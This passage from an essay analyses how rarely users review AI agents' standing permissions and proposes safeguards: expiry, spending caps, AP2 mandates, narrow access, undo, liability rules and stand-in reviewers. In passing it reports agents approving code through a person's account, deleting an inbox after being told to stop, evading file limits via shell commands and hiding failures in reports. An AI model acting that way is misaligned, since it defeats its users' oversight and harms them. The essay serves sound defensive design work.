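But using a product does not reliably lead people to review its access. Many of the Google users rarely or never reviewed their connected apps, even though they had used one within the past week. Checking an agent's work is also different from checking what it is allowed to do. A programmer who reads every changed line may not know which folders the agent can open. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active, which suggests that even professionals can lose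 track of them.

These arguments suggest that the rate for agents is between that of the Medicare members and the average for subscriptions. This is a wide range, because the subscription average is about 25 times the Medicare rate.

### Three estimates

The estimates below are for unprompted reviews, meaning those users do without a reminder, an approval prompt or a visible failure. They are judgments based on the cases above and have no statistical margin of error.

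| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly review rate, λ | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Average wait for a review | 100 months | 25 months | 5.6 months |
| Half have reviewed after | 69 months | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| Not reviewed after one year | 89% | 61% | 9% |
| Not reviewed after two years | 79% | 38% | 1% |

The low estimate assumes that people treat an agent's permissions much as new Medicare members treated their plans. It also assumes that about 70% of reviews end in a change, so a 0.7% rate of changes implies a 1% rate of reviews, and that using the agent doesn't encourage reviews. This could fit an agent that sorts mail in the background for someone who rarely opens the agent.

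The middle estimate is close to the rate for the subscription service with the least attentive subscribers and to the upper end of what Google users reported. People probably exaggerate such habits, so choosing the upper end assumes that frequent contact with an agent makes up for the exaggeration. Of the three estimates, this is the best guess for someone like Ruth, who uses her agent every day and is happy with it.

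The high estimate applies the subscription average unchanged. It is accurate only if something reminds users of the agent's access as regularly as a charge reminds them of a subscription, and if users who think about whether to keep the agent also look at its permissions. Some users surely do this, but it is hard to defend the claim that most do.

All three columns assume that every user has the same λ, so they probably understate how many people never look. If the middle estimate of 4% is an average of one quarter of users at 13% and three quarters at 1%, the share who have not reviewed is 71% rather than 61% after one year, and 60% rather than 38% after two.

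Ruth's agent can still write to removal firms, although she moved in August. By the end of December, she has not needed this permission for about four months. The chance that she has not reviewed the agent in that time is 96% on the low estimate, 85% on the middle one and 45% on the high one. Even if she does review it, she might miss the permission if the settings show it only as part of a general right to send email.

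### The data that could replace these estimates

A provider could settle much of this by tracking everyone who granted a standing permission in, say, January, and publishing the share who had opened the page listing that permission within 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The count should include people who stopped using the agent if it still has access to their accounts, since they are the least likely to look.

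Four further details would make the numbers much more useful:

- **What led to the visit.** Someone who opens the page because of a reminder or an error, or to add a calendar, has not made an unprompted review.
- **What the user did.** The provider should report separately how many visits ended with narrower permissions, broader ones or no change.
- **How visits were distributed.** The share of users with no visits in a year says more about neglected agents than the average number of visits does.
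- **Which controls the page covered.** A user who checks her connected accounts may not have looked at the agent's memory or its "always allow" rules.

Anthropic's figures on allow rules suggest that companies can already count such things, at least for some products. But counts would not show why the remaining users did not review their agents. To find out, a provider could send a plain reminder to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half then withdrew a permission. A second trial could add a one-click way to withdraw access, to see how many others the effort had put off.

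## Limits that hold without the user: expiry, caps, narrow access and delay

On the middle estimate, 38% of users will not have reviewed their agent after two years. Only safeguards that need no review protect these users. We can judge such a safeguard by asking what it does if the user never comes back.

### How much an expiry date helps

An expiry date ends a permission after a set time unless the user renews it, like the newspaper trial subscriptions that ended automatically. If Ruth never comes back to renew her agent's access, it stops on that date.

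Expiry also shortens the average wait before a permission gets its first check, meaning a settings review, a careful renewal or the end of the access. Suppose the permission lasts T months. The first month of waiting always counts. The second counts only if Ruth did no review in the first, which has probability 1 − λ. The third counts only if she did none in the first two, and so on up to month T. The average wait is therefore

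1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − λ)^T) / λ.

Expiry after six months shortens the average wait most for the least attentive users. The wait falls from 5.6 months to 3.9 on the high estimate (λ = 0.18), from 25 to 5.4 on the middle estimate (λ = 0.04) and from 100 to 5.9 on the low estimate (λ = 0.01).

These figures assume that every renewal is careful. Let q be the share of renewals in which the user really considers whether to keep the permission. She reaches the expiry date without a review with probability (1 − λ)^T, and if she then renews by reflex, another T months begin. If A is the average wait from the formula above and W is the wait when some renewals are careless, then W = A + (1 − q)(1 − λ)^T × W, which gives

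W = A / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − λ)^T).

The table shows W in months for a six-month expiry.

| Careful renewals | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Half | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| One in four | 19.9 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| One in ten | 38.3 | 18.4 | 5.3 |
| One in twenty | 55.4 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| None, or no expiry | 100 | 25 | 5.6 |

On the middle estimate, expiry shortens the wait by almost 20 months if all renewals are careful, but by less than seven months if only one in ten is. The table covers only users who always renew. If a user ignores the request, the access ends after six months whatever q is, so expiry protects an absent user better than one who clicks "renew" without reading.

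Asking more often is not always safer. Suppose λ is 0.04 and Ruth considers half of her six-monthly renewals, for an average wait of 8.9 months. If the agent asked every three months and she grew so tired of being asked that she considered only one renewal in ten, the wait would rise to 14.1 months. The shorter period is better only if she still considers at least about a quarter of the renewals.

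### Routine approval in companies

The closest evidence on careless renewal comes from large companies, where managers periodically confirm or revoke employees' access to files and systems. Regulators require these access reviews in many industries.

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a real-world case study in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the access rights they checked. Ten specialists surveyed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated, on average, that 22.8% of access rights in medium and large organizations are excessive. If that figure held in the case study, reviewers caught at most one excessive right in 19. An expiry date would then achieve little for anyone who always renews, because so few renewals would involve a careful check.

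The comparison is rough because the specialists were estimating for organizations in general. A low removal rate can also mean that a company grants access carefully, according to *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018).

Still, reviewers are likely to approve too much. Groll (2025) explains that an unsure reviewer tends to confirm access because somebody presumably approved it for a reason. An employee who wrongly loses access also notices at once, while unneeded access rarely causes trouble until somebody abuses it. Ruth, too, would notice by her next appointment if her calendar had been disconnected by mistake.

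Some managers skip the reviews altogether. Mudzunga (2022), in *User Resistance to the Access Review Component of SailPoint IdentityIQ by Managers*, found that such managers at a South African bank feared making errors, had trouble using the software, or saw neither value in a review nor consequences for missing one. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed said that a reminder email raised participation, but another said that some colleagues filter such emails automatically and never read them. When one company required reviewers to write a note explaining each decision, one reviewer typed question marks in every box.

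People review access rights better when they have the information they need. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictitious marketing department and 160 access rights to review, half of them excessive. Students who saw no preselected answer took 26 minutes on average and removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive rights. Preselecting "reject" for another group raised the average number of removals from 67.5 to 77.2 but did not make the decisions more accurate.

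Two students apparently made no effort and kept the preselected answer every time, so one accepted everything and the other rejected everything. Two people are weak evidence, but their behavior matches that of the Medicare members, who mostly went along with whichever plan was the default.

Ruth's task is easier than a manager's. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) reports from interviews that scale, technical complexity and frequency are among the things that make company reviews difficult, and Ruth has only a few permissions to review, all her own. A renewal screen could show her what the agent did with each one and preselect "end" for those it had not used. She would probably find more to remove than the managers did, since 43% of the Google users who had to look at their connected apps found something to remove.

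The renewal also has to come from Ruth. An agent that can operate her browser might be able to click "renew" itself. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that required approval before new code could enter the main version of its software. For 71 changes, an AI agent submitted the approval through a person's account. The records showed which account approved each change, but not who made the decision. A product can avoid this problem by requiring Ruth to confirm the renewal in a way the agent cannot imitate, such as with a fingerprint on her phone.

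### Spending caps

A cap limits how much an agent can spend or do in a given period, whether or not anyone is watching. But a monthly cap limits only each month's loss. If Ruth never comes back, the budget refills every month for as long as the permission lasts.

Suppose she allows purchases of up to $40 each. An agent that made ten unwanted purchases a day could spend $12,000 in 30 days without breaking that limit. Adding a total of $300 a month would reduce the worst case to $300 a month, and a six-month expiry would set a maximum for the whole period:

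maximum loss = $300 × 6 = $1,800.

Without the expiry, there is no maximum loss. At the middle estimate of 25 months to her first review, Ruth would lose an average of $7,500 by then if the agent wasted the full budget every month. With a six-month expiry, she would lose about $5,500 if she always renewed but thought about the decision only one time in ten.

Small losses are harder to prevent because each one looks like normal spending. An agent that adds $3 a day in unnecessary delivery fees costs Ruth about $90 a month, which is well within both limits. A cap low enough to stop this would also block purchases she wants.

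Limits on each recipient or on the number of payments leave similar gaps. A cap of $50 per shop still allows $1,000 across 20 shops. *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)*, a help page from the payment provider Dakota, therefore covers both a limit for each recipient and a limit for all recipients together. Dakota notes elsewhere in its documentation that limiting the number of payments does not limit the amount of money.

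Caps can also apply to messages, deletions or new contacts. One agent kept clearing its user's inbox after the user, a safety researcher, told it to stop. A limit of 20 deletions a day would have saved most of the inbox. Caps work less well when a single action does the damage, as when one message gave a stranger Matt Robb's home address.

### What Google's payment protocol enforces

A spending cap is more reliable if a shop or payment company can check it than if it depends on the agent to obey. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, to allow such checks. It has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group.

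AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that has to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If Ruth wanted it to do this while she was away, the process would have four steps:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a digital record of what it may buy and on what terms.
2. Ruth reads the mandate on a screen that no language model controls and approves it, for instance with her fingerprint. The signed mandate works only with her agent's cryptographic key.
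3. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs a second mandate for that particular purchase.
4. The shop checks the items and the seller against Ruth's limits. The company that supplies her payment details, and sometimes the card network, checks the payment limits. They must use ordinary software for this, not a language model, and reject anything outside the limits.

The shop can also refuse to go ahead until Ruth confirms, for example if her request doesn't identify a specific product.

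AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on payments. The examples in the table come from different sample mandates.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Amount of each payment | At most $200 |
| Total budget | $1,000 |
| Repeat payments | Monthly, at most 12 |
| Recipients | One named shop |
| Payment dates | March 31 to April 30, 2026 |
| Expiry of the mandate | One hour after it is created |

The sample mandate with the one-hour expiry also has the $200 limit and names a single shop. If Ruth signed it and never came back, she could lose at most $200, provided nobody accepted the mandate twice.

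But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't require an expiry date. It only recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. An app could ask Ruth to sign a mandate with no end date, which would be another standing permission. The maximum number of repeat payments is optional too. AP2 makes it possible to enforce good limits, but the app still has to propose them and Ruth has to read them.

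A total budget is also harder to enforce than a price limit. A payment company can check a single price against the mandate, but to enforce a budget it has to keep a running total of earlier payments. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker but still makes it responsible for not using one mandate for several different purchases, so a careful payment company would check for reuse itself.

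### Access for one task

A permission can also end when its task does, which security specialists call just-in-time access. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis to build a Zero Trust-based Remote Work Environment* (2024) recommends it for outsiders who need to use an organization's systems. They have access only while they perform the task, and the system then revokes it automatically.

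Under this rule, Ruth's agent would have lost its permission to write to removal firms when she moved in August. A six-month expiry would have left the permission in place until February.

Task-limited access suits jobs with a clear end. Answering routine mail never ends, so a permission for that needs an expiry date instead. Limiting access by task also requires working out which permissions each task needs. Of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner examined, five predict suitable permissions from context, such as the user's request. Another, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of privileges needed. These designs save the user from writing rules, but a wrong prediction can give the agent too much access, or too little to finish the job.

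Some coding agents start with narrow access, which protects even a programmer who never opens the settings. Zhong and colleagues compared how the built-in file tools of six products treat files outside the project folder by default. Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot block access to them. Codex asks before reading them and blocks changes, Claude Code and OpenCode ask before doing either, and Cursor allows both.

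The agents can often get around these limits because they can also run commands on the computer's command line, where the rules for built-in tools don't apply. If a built-in tool won't open a file, for instance, a one-word command may still open it. This loophole played a part in 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports.

A sandbox is stricter because it confines the agent's commands to certain files, but it can block ordinary work such as running tests. The product then offers to run the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. If access is too narrow, users may therefore remove the limit altogether and not restore it.

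### Delay and undo

A delay, like the countdown Yan proposed, helps only if somebody looks before the action takes effect. Suppose Ruth's agent announces a risky action on its settings page and waits a week before taking it. If she has a 4% chance of opening that page in a given month, the chance that she opens it that week is about 1%. Even at 18% a month, it is only about 5%. The delay would be far more useful if the announcement appeared in the summary she reads every evening.

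Someone else may object in Ruth's place. If the agent tries to close a joint bank account, the bank could notify the other holder, who has a reason to object. But this works only if the other person learns of the action in time and stands to lose by it. A shop, for example, has no reason to object to an order Ruth didn't want.

Undo can help even when users discover the harm late, as long as the original still exists. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, users noticed it only later in 10% and never in 8%. A ten-minute delay would have helped neither group, but a copy kept for several months might have helped the first. The cases that users never noticed typically involved silent leaks of passwords or keys. The owner can replace a stolen key but cannot take back what a thief has already read.

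Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines delay with undo. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. It also saves intermediate versions, so the agent can inspect what a command did and reverse it.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents left the changes in place because they seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed fewer responses from the user.

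If the user never comes back, the agent's changes to her files never take effect. This is good for a programmer's files, but it would leave Ruth's dentist without a reply. The user can also be as careless in the final check as in a renewal, so saved versions remain useful after she has accepted the changes.

These copies have to be kept long enough for someone to notice that the original is gone. Thirty days is probably enough for a deleted dinner invitation, but if the agent deletes a tax receipt in May, Ruth may not look for it until the following spring.

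### When a lapse does harm

Every limit in this section can also stop an agent from doing something its user needs. A permission may expire while Ruth is hiking without a phone signal, or the agent may reach its spending cap after booking her flight but before booking the hotel.

Payments are a particular problem because they may fail late. Dakota warns that a payment over the budget may fail only on its due date, days after the agent scheduled it, leaving the payee unpaid with no earlier warning to anyone. If the payment was for Ruth's home insurance, she could be left without cover. Dakota offers a way to check the remaining budget before scheduling a payment.

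Renewal requests also add to the prompts that people already tire of. Ten permissions that each expire twice a year produce 20 requests a year. Putting them all on one screen would reduce the interruptions to two, but each would take longer. The students whose access reviews took longer reported more frustration.

A permission should expire by default if keeping it is expected to cost more than ending it. Suppose an unreviewed permission causes an average of $2 of harm a month. On the middle estimate it would otherwise last another 25 months, so ending it saves $50. If there is a 5% chance that Ruth still needs to contact removal firms, and a lapse would cause her $20 of trouble, ending that permission has an expected cost of $1, so it should expire by default. If there is a 95% chance that she still needs the agent to pay her home insurance, and a lapse could cost $1,000, the expected cost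 is $950, so that permission should stay in place.

An agent also does not have to lose all its access at once. The table compares four things that could happen when Ruth fails to renew.

| After the lapse, the agent can... | Risk that remains | What Ruth loses |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | Misuse of data the company already holds | All its help, including warnings |
| only read | The company keeps collecting private data | Payments and replies |
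| read and prepare drafts | The same, plus a queue she may approve carelessly | Payments and replies until she approves them |
| read and pay listed bills | The same as reading, plus limited losses on those bills | Other payments and replies |

With read-only access, the agent can notice an unpaid bill and warn Ruth, but it can't spend her money or delete her files. The restriction also has to cover every way of sending information out, because an agent that can read her mail and open any web address could pass on what it has read.

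Read-only access should also end eventually. If Ruth never came back, permanent read-only access would let the company keep collecting her mail while the agent sent warnings that nobody read. Schira suggests that companies could review high-risk access, which allows transactions, every quarter and read-only access once a year. An agent could follow the same schedule, losing its power to act after three months without a renewal and its power to read after twelve.

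Essential bills need a separate, narrow permission that does not lapse with the others. With limits like those in AP2, Ruth could let the agent pay her insurer once a month, up to $120 each time, until the policy ends. The agent could spend at most $1,440 a year this way, all of it with a company she had chosen, and her home would stay insured even if she let her other permissions expire.

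## Who can review an agent in the user's place

A spending cap allows any payment below it, including ones Ruth doesn't want. If she has stopped looking, a stand-in reviewer has to judge those payments. This is a person, company or automated system that checks the agent in her place. Payment cards have had a similar arrangement for decades.

### How card fraud protection works

When a thief uses a stolen card number, the bank often notices before the cardholder does. Its software compares each payment with her usual spending, and the bank can decline an unusual one or ask her about it. US law limits her share of the loss, so the bank or the shop pays for most of the fraud that gets through, which gives both a reason to keep watching.

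The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. If the thief had only the card number, as in an online order, the cardholder owes nothing. This protection applies even if the cardholder misses the deadlines for disputing a billing error, and anyone can alert the issuer on her behalf.

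Debit cards have stricter deadlines, and *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out those for a lost or stolen card.

| When the bank hears about it | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of her learning of the loss | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the statement that shows the first unauthorized payment | $500 |
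| Later still | Up to $500 from the first 60 days, plus every later payment until the bank hears |

The two days begin when Ruth learns that her card is gone. The 60 days begin when the bank sends the statement, whether or not she opens it. Suppose a fraudster takes $100 from her bank account on the 15th of every month without using her card, and the bank sends the first statement on January 31. If she notices in late December, the bank has to refund the payments from January to March. She can lose the $900 taken from April to December if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented those payments.

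The law is more lenient toward customers who are careless than toward those who fail to report a problem. Benton explains that a customer who writes her PIN on her debit card does not lose any protection. The bank must also allow her extra time to report if she was in the hospital or on a long trip.

Even the credit card rule helps only if someone spots the fraud. If a small false charge looks normal to the bank's software and Ruth pays her bill without reading it, she pays for the fraud. Card protection makes an inattentive person much safer, but mainly against large or unusual payments.

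### Why an agent's mistakes fall outside it

These limits cover only unauthorized payments, and Ruth authorized her agent. Under the CFPB's credit card rules, someone who lends a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person overspends, until she tells the issuer that the permission has ended. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to software and says that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible to her bank for what follows. Ruth therefore loses at most $50 if a thief spends $400 on her credit card, but she may lose the full $400 if her agent spends it because it misunderstood her.

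With a credit card, she can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that the shop usually bears the cost of such disputes. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that the current rules would give her no right to contest an agent's mistake on a debit payment, and it wants the CFPB to change them.

Banks are writing contracts that make customers responsible for their AI agents. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, the bank may treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came from the customer, and the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access. According to the CFPB, a contract cannot raise a customer's liability for unauthorized transfers above the legal limits. That protection does not help the customer if the agent's transfer counts as authorized. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer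 Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability terms for agents are unfair.

Other banks try to keep agents out. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, though some services can still get read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

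These restrictions protect customers who never check their agents, but they also suit the banks. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A bank that stops an agent from emptying Ruth's account may also be stopping it from finding her a better savings rate, and she can't easily tell what the bank's motive is.

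### What an agent provider would have to add

A bank can see what an agent spent but not necessarily what the shopper asked for, which is the problem that PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes. Only the agent's provider is likely to have both. To give Ruth something like a cardholder's protection, it would need five things:

1. **A record of what she authorized.** Goodwin advises providers to record what the user reviewed, when, and under what conditions. A ticked box is not enough.
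2. **A check on each action.** Something other than the agent has to compare the action with that record. Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to enforce the limits the user set and keep records of each transaction.
3. **A limit on her loss.** Somebody else has to pay the rest.
4. **A generous deadline.** At a review rate of 4% a month, only about 8% of users would review their agent within two months, so a 60-day deadline would expire too early for most of them. Within two years, 62% would.
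5. **A way to stop the agent.** If Ruth or somebody acting for her withdraws a permission, this has to take effect before the next transaction.

The third item is the hardest to find. American Express has come closest, with a purchase protection plan for AI agents announced in April 2026, when few people were using agents to shop (Fortune, 2026). Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover the full price if a registered agent bought something different from what the customer had approved. The agent must have sent American Express a record of that approval, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. The company may refuse claims where the request was a matter of taste, such as a request for the "best" hotel.

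That exclusion is understandable, but people often talk to assistants in just that way. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never mentioned the layover because she assumed any ticket would be usable. Whether the provider owes her anything is unsettled and depends on the facts of each case. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) suggests liability and insurance could encourage safer agents, but methods for pricing failures and assigning responsibility are still at an early stage.

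Money is also the easy case because somebody can refund it. No provider can refund Matt Robb's home address.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress could oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress appeared to neglect oversight mainly because it preferred alarms, which leave much of the searching to others.

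A settings review is a kind of patrol, and Ruth rarely does one. Alarms take much less effort from her, but they work only if somebody notices the harm, has a reason to report it and can reach a person who will act. The table applies these conditions to her agent.

| Harm | Who might notice | Would they complain? |
|---|---|---|
| A large, unusual payment | The bank | Yes, it may block the payment |
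| Repeated messages to a removal firm | The firm | Perhaps, but it may just ignore them |
| A private message sent to the wrong person | The recipient | Probably, if they know Ruth |
| $3 a day in unnecessary delivery fees | The shop | No, it earns the money |
| A poor deal when a better one was available | Nobody | No |
| A company collecting mail it no longer needs | Only the company | Unlikely |
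| A permission that the agent no longer uses | Nobody, until the agent uses it | No |

Banks notice some things that customers have not reported. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) describes one case. But a bank is concerned only with its own accounts, and it would not know that the agent had sent Ruth's medical history to a removal firm.

A warning can also fail to reach her. If the removal firm replies, "Why do you keep writing to us?", the agent that handles her mail may read the complaint, apologize and file it away. The person most likely to have noticed the problem has then reported it to the agent that caused it. Messages from an agent should therefore give recipients a way, outside the agent's control, to reach the user or the provider.

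Some harms may arise between agents. The central concern of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is that agents from different organizations can interact in ways that no single organization's controls can reach. Suppose Ruth's agent haggles with a shop's agent and regularly pays 5% too much. Every purchase is within her limits, each company's records look normal, and Ruth has no other price to compare with.

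Someone has to check regularly for the last four harms in the table. If Ruth won't, there are four main candidates to do it for her.

### Four possible stand-ins

| Stand-in | What it can see | What it knows of Ruth's wishes | Conflict of interest | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI model | Every action, if it has the records | What she has told the agent | The agent's maker usually supplies it | Low if the data stays where it is |
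| Provider | Actions by all its users' agents | Little about her in particular | Reviews cost money, and broad access makes the agent more useful | Staff may read her messages |
| Employer's administrator | Her work accounts | The employer's rules, not her own | The employer may want to monitor her | Her boss learns how she works |
| Relative or adviser | Whatever she shares | Often the most | May want her money or control over her | Someone she knows reads her mail |

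**A second AI model** is the only candidate that can check every action at any hour, and the only one with good performance data. Claude Code's auto mode blocked most of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but the test covered single actions by a coding agent. It did not measure whether a model can detect that Ruth no longer needs a permission. A model that predicted her answers from her past approvals would repeat any careless ones.

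Regular checking can make up for mediocre judgment, up to a point. Suppose a model examines Ruth's permissions once a month and has a 50% chance each time of spotting one she no longer needs. The chance that it misses that permission three months in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A user with a 4% monthly review rate has an 88% chance of not looking at all in that time.

But this assumes that each month's review is independent of the last. If the model misses the removal-firm permission because it doesn't know that Ruth has moved, it will miss it the next month too. It will also flag some permissions that she still needs. If she has nine of these and it wrongly flags each one in 5% of monthly reviews, it will make about five such mistakes a year. That is tolerable if it asks her to confirm or suspends the permission in a way she can undo with one tap, but not if it cancels her insurance payment.

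A sensible compromise is to let the second model narrow the agent's access but never widen it. If it narrows access by mistake, Ruth loses some convenience, which she will notice. The second model still needs to be checked, though. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that people may struggle to verify whether this works. Two models from one company may also miss the same problems.

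**The provider** can see patterns that are invisible in one account. If 3,000 agents start to overpay the same shop, each user sees one slightly expensive order, but the provider could see the fault. Some providers already run their own checks. xAI describes an automated review of each of Grok Bot's actions, and Anthropic's safety systems flag some Claude Code sessions.

Neither of these is a review of whether a user still wants the access she granted. Meta's and OpenAI's permission settings help a user who checks, but they don't commit either company to checking for her.

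Providers also have little reason to recommend less access, because an agent that can't read the user's mail is a worse product. They would have a reason if they had to pay for some of the harm, as card issuers do. But they would also have a reason to look more closely at private messages, so a liability rule should specify what they may inspect.

**An employer's administrator** has clear authority, but only over work. When Ruth connected her work calendar in June, her new employer gained a reason to review that connection, and probably the power to cut it. It has no authority over her bank account or private email. Company reviewers also tend to confirm access when they are unsure, as Groll explained.

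**A relative or adviser** may know that Ruth has moved house, which no log would reveal as clearly. The weakness is that relatives have review rates too. If Ruth and her sister each have an independent 4% chance of reviewing the agent in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.96² = 7.8%.

The average wait falls from 25 months to about 13. The second figure may be too optimistic, because each sister may assume that the other is looking.

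Relatives are probably more useful for answering alarms. Ruth could choose her sister to get a message when the agent pays someone new more than $200, with a button that only pauses the agent. Her sister would not have to remember anything or read any mail, and could not spend Ruth's money. Card fraud law already allows for such helpers. A bank must accept notice from a third party acting for a debit card customer, though Benton notes that it may ask for proof that the person is acting for the customer.

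A controlling partner could use the same alerts to track what Ruth buys, so she should be able to see who gets them and remove any recipient without giving a reason.

### The case for restoring human attention

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that products should instead help people pay attention again, because today's agents wear down the abilities that oversight needs. The more work a system does, the less practice its user gets, and the less she knows about the situation when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

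Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it. Companies often train or evaluate agents on users' approvals. A tired user approves whatever sounds fluent, so training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make her less likely to look closely. Ruth's evening summary could become more pleasant and less informative in this way.

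Their remedies include deliberate friction, training, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They drew these from research on automation and other fields but did not test them together on agents. Most of the remedies suit an organization that pays people to oversee agents better than they suit Ruth.

| Measure | Paid staff | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | A manager can schedule them | Nobody takes over when she stops |
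| Training | An employer can require it | She may accept a few minutes at set-up |
| Planted errors, to see who still catches them | A miss can lead to a break or retraining | A miss could lead to narrower access, but she may resent the test |
| Recording her own view before seeing the agent's | Practical for important decisions | Practical for a large purchase |
| Extra confirmation before consequential actions | Practical | Practical if it is rare |
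| Reviewers who don't benefit from approving | A company can separate the roles | Possible only with a stand-in |

The fourth measure is the most promising for consumers. Before an agent shows a shopper a $900 laptop, it could ask how much she wants to spend. If she answers $600, she can compare the agent's choice with her own figure. This prevents what Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring, where people agree with a recommendation because they saw it before they had formed a view.

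Friction has drawbacks, though. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Consumers, unlike hospital nurses, can switch to a product with less friction. Monitoring reviewers for signs of fatigue is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge performance.

The larger difficulty is that friction only works when the user is present. A more carefully designed approval prompt does not help with a permission that no longer produces prompts. Mitchell and colleagues are thinking of a worker worn out by hundreds of approvals, whereas Ruth is at her new job and has not thought about removal firms since August. Their evidence of declining skill also comes largely from demanding work such as programming, and Ruth probably doesn't need much practice to recognize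 that she has already moved.

If a second model has handled everything in the user's place for a year and then asks her to decide on a disputed payment, she will know little about what led to it. The request should therefore include what the agent did, what she originally allowed and what will happen if she doesn't answer. This information should come from the raw records, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures in their own reports.

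The two positions also overlap. Mitchell and colleagues object that users carry almost all the burden of oversight. They propose a second human check for consequential actions and "guardian agents" that would notice when oversight is failing and step in to help. For paid staff, their program looks better than handing the job to software. For a personal agent, it makes sense to interrupt the user only for the few decisions that are hard to undo and leave routine checks to a stand-in.

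### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get a loan. The supplier must design such a system so that people can interpret its output, watch for anomalies, override it and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware that they may trust it too much. An organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

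These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

If Ruth lived in Dublin, the oversight duties would normally not apply to her agent, because sorting private mail and buying train tickets are not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on organizations that use it, so she would not have to review anything. Suppliers are not exempt. If a personal product did count as high-risk, its maker would still have to design it so that she could oversee it.

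Even then, she would only have the means to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. The duty to put a trained person in charge falls on organizations. From December 2027, if Ruth's new employer used an agent to rank job applicants, it would have to appoint somebody to oversee that agent, but it would have no such duty for the agent that reads her work calendar.
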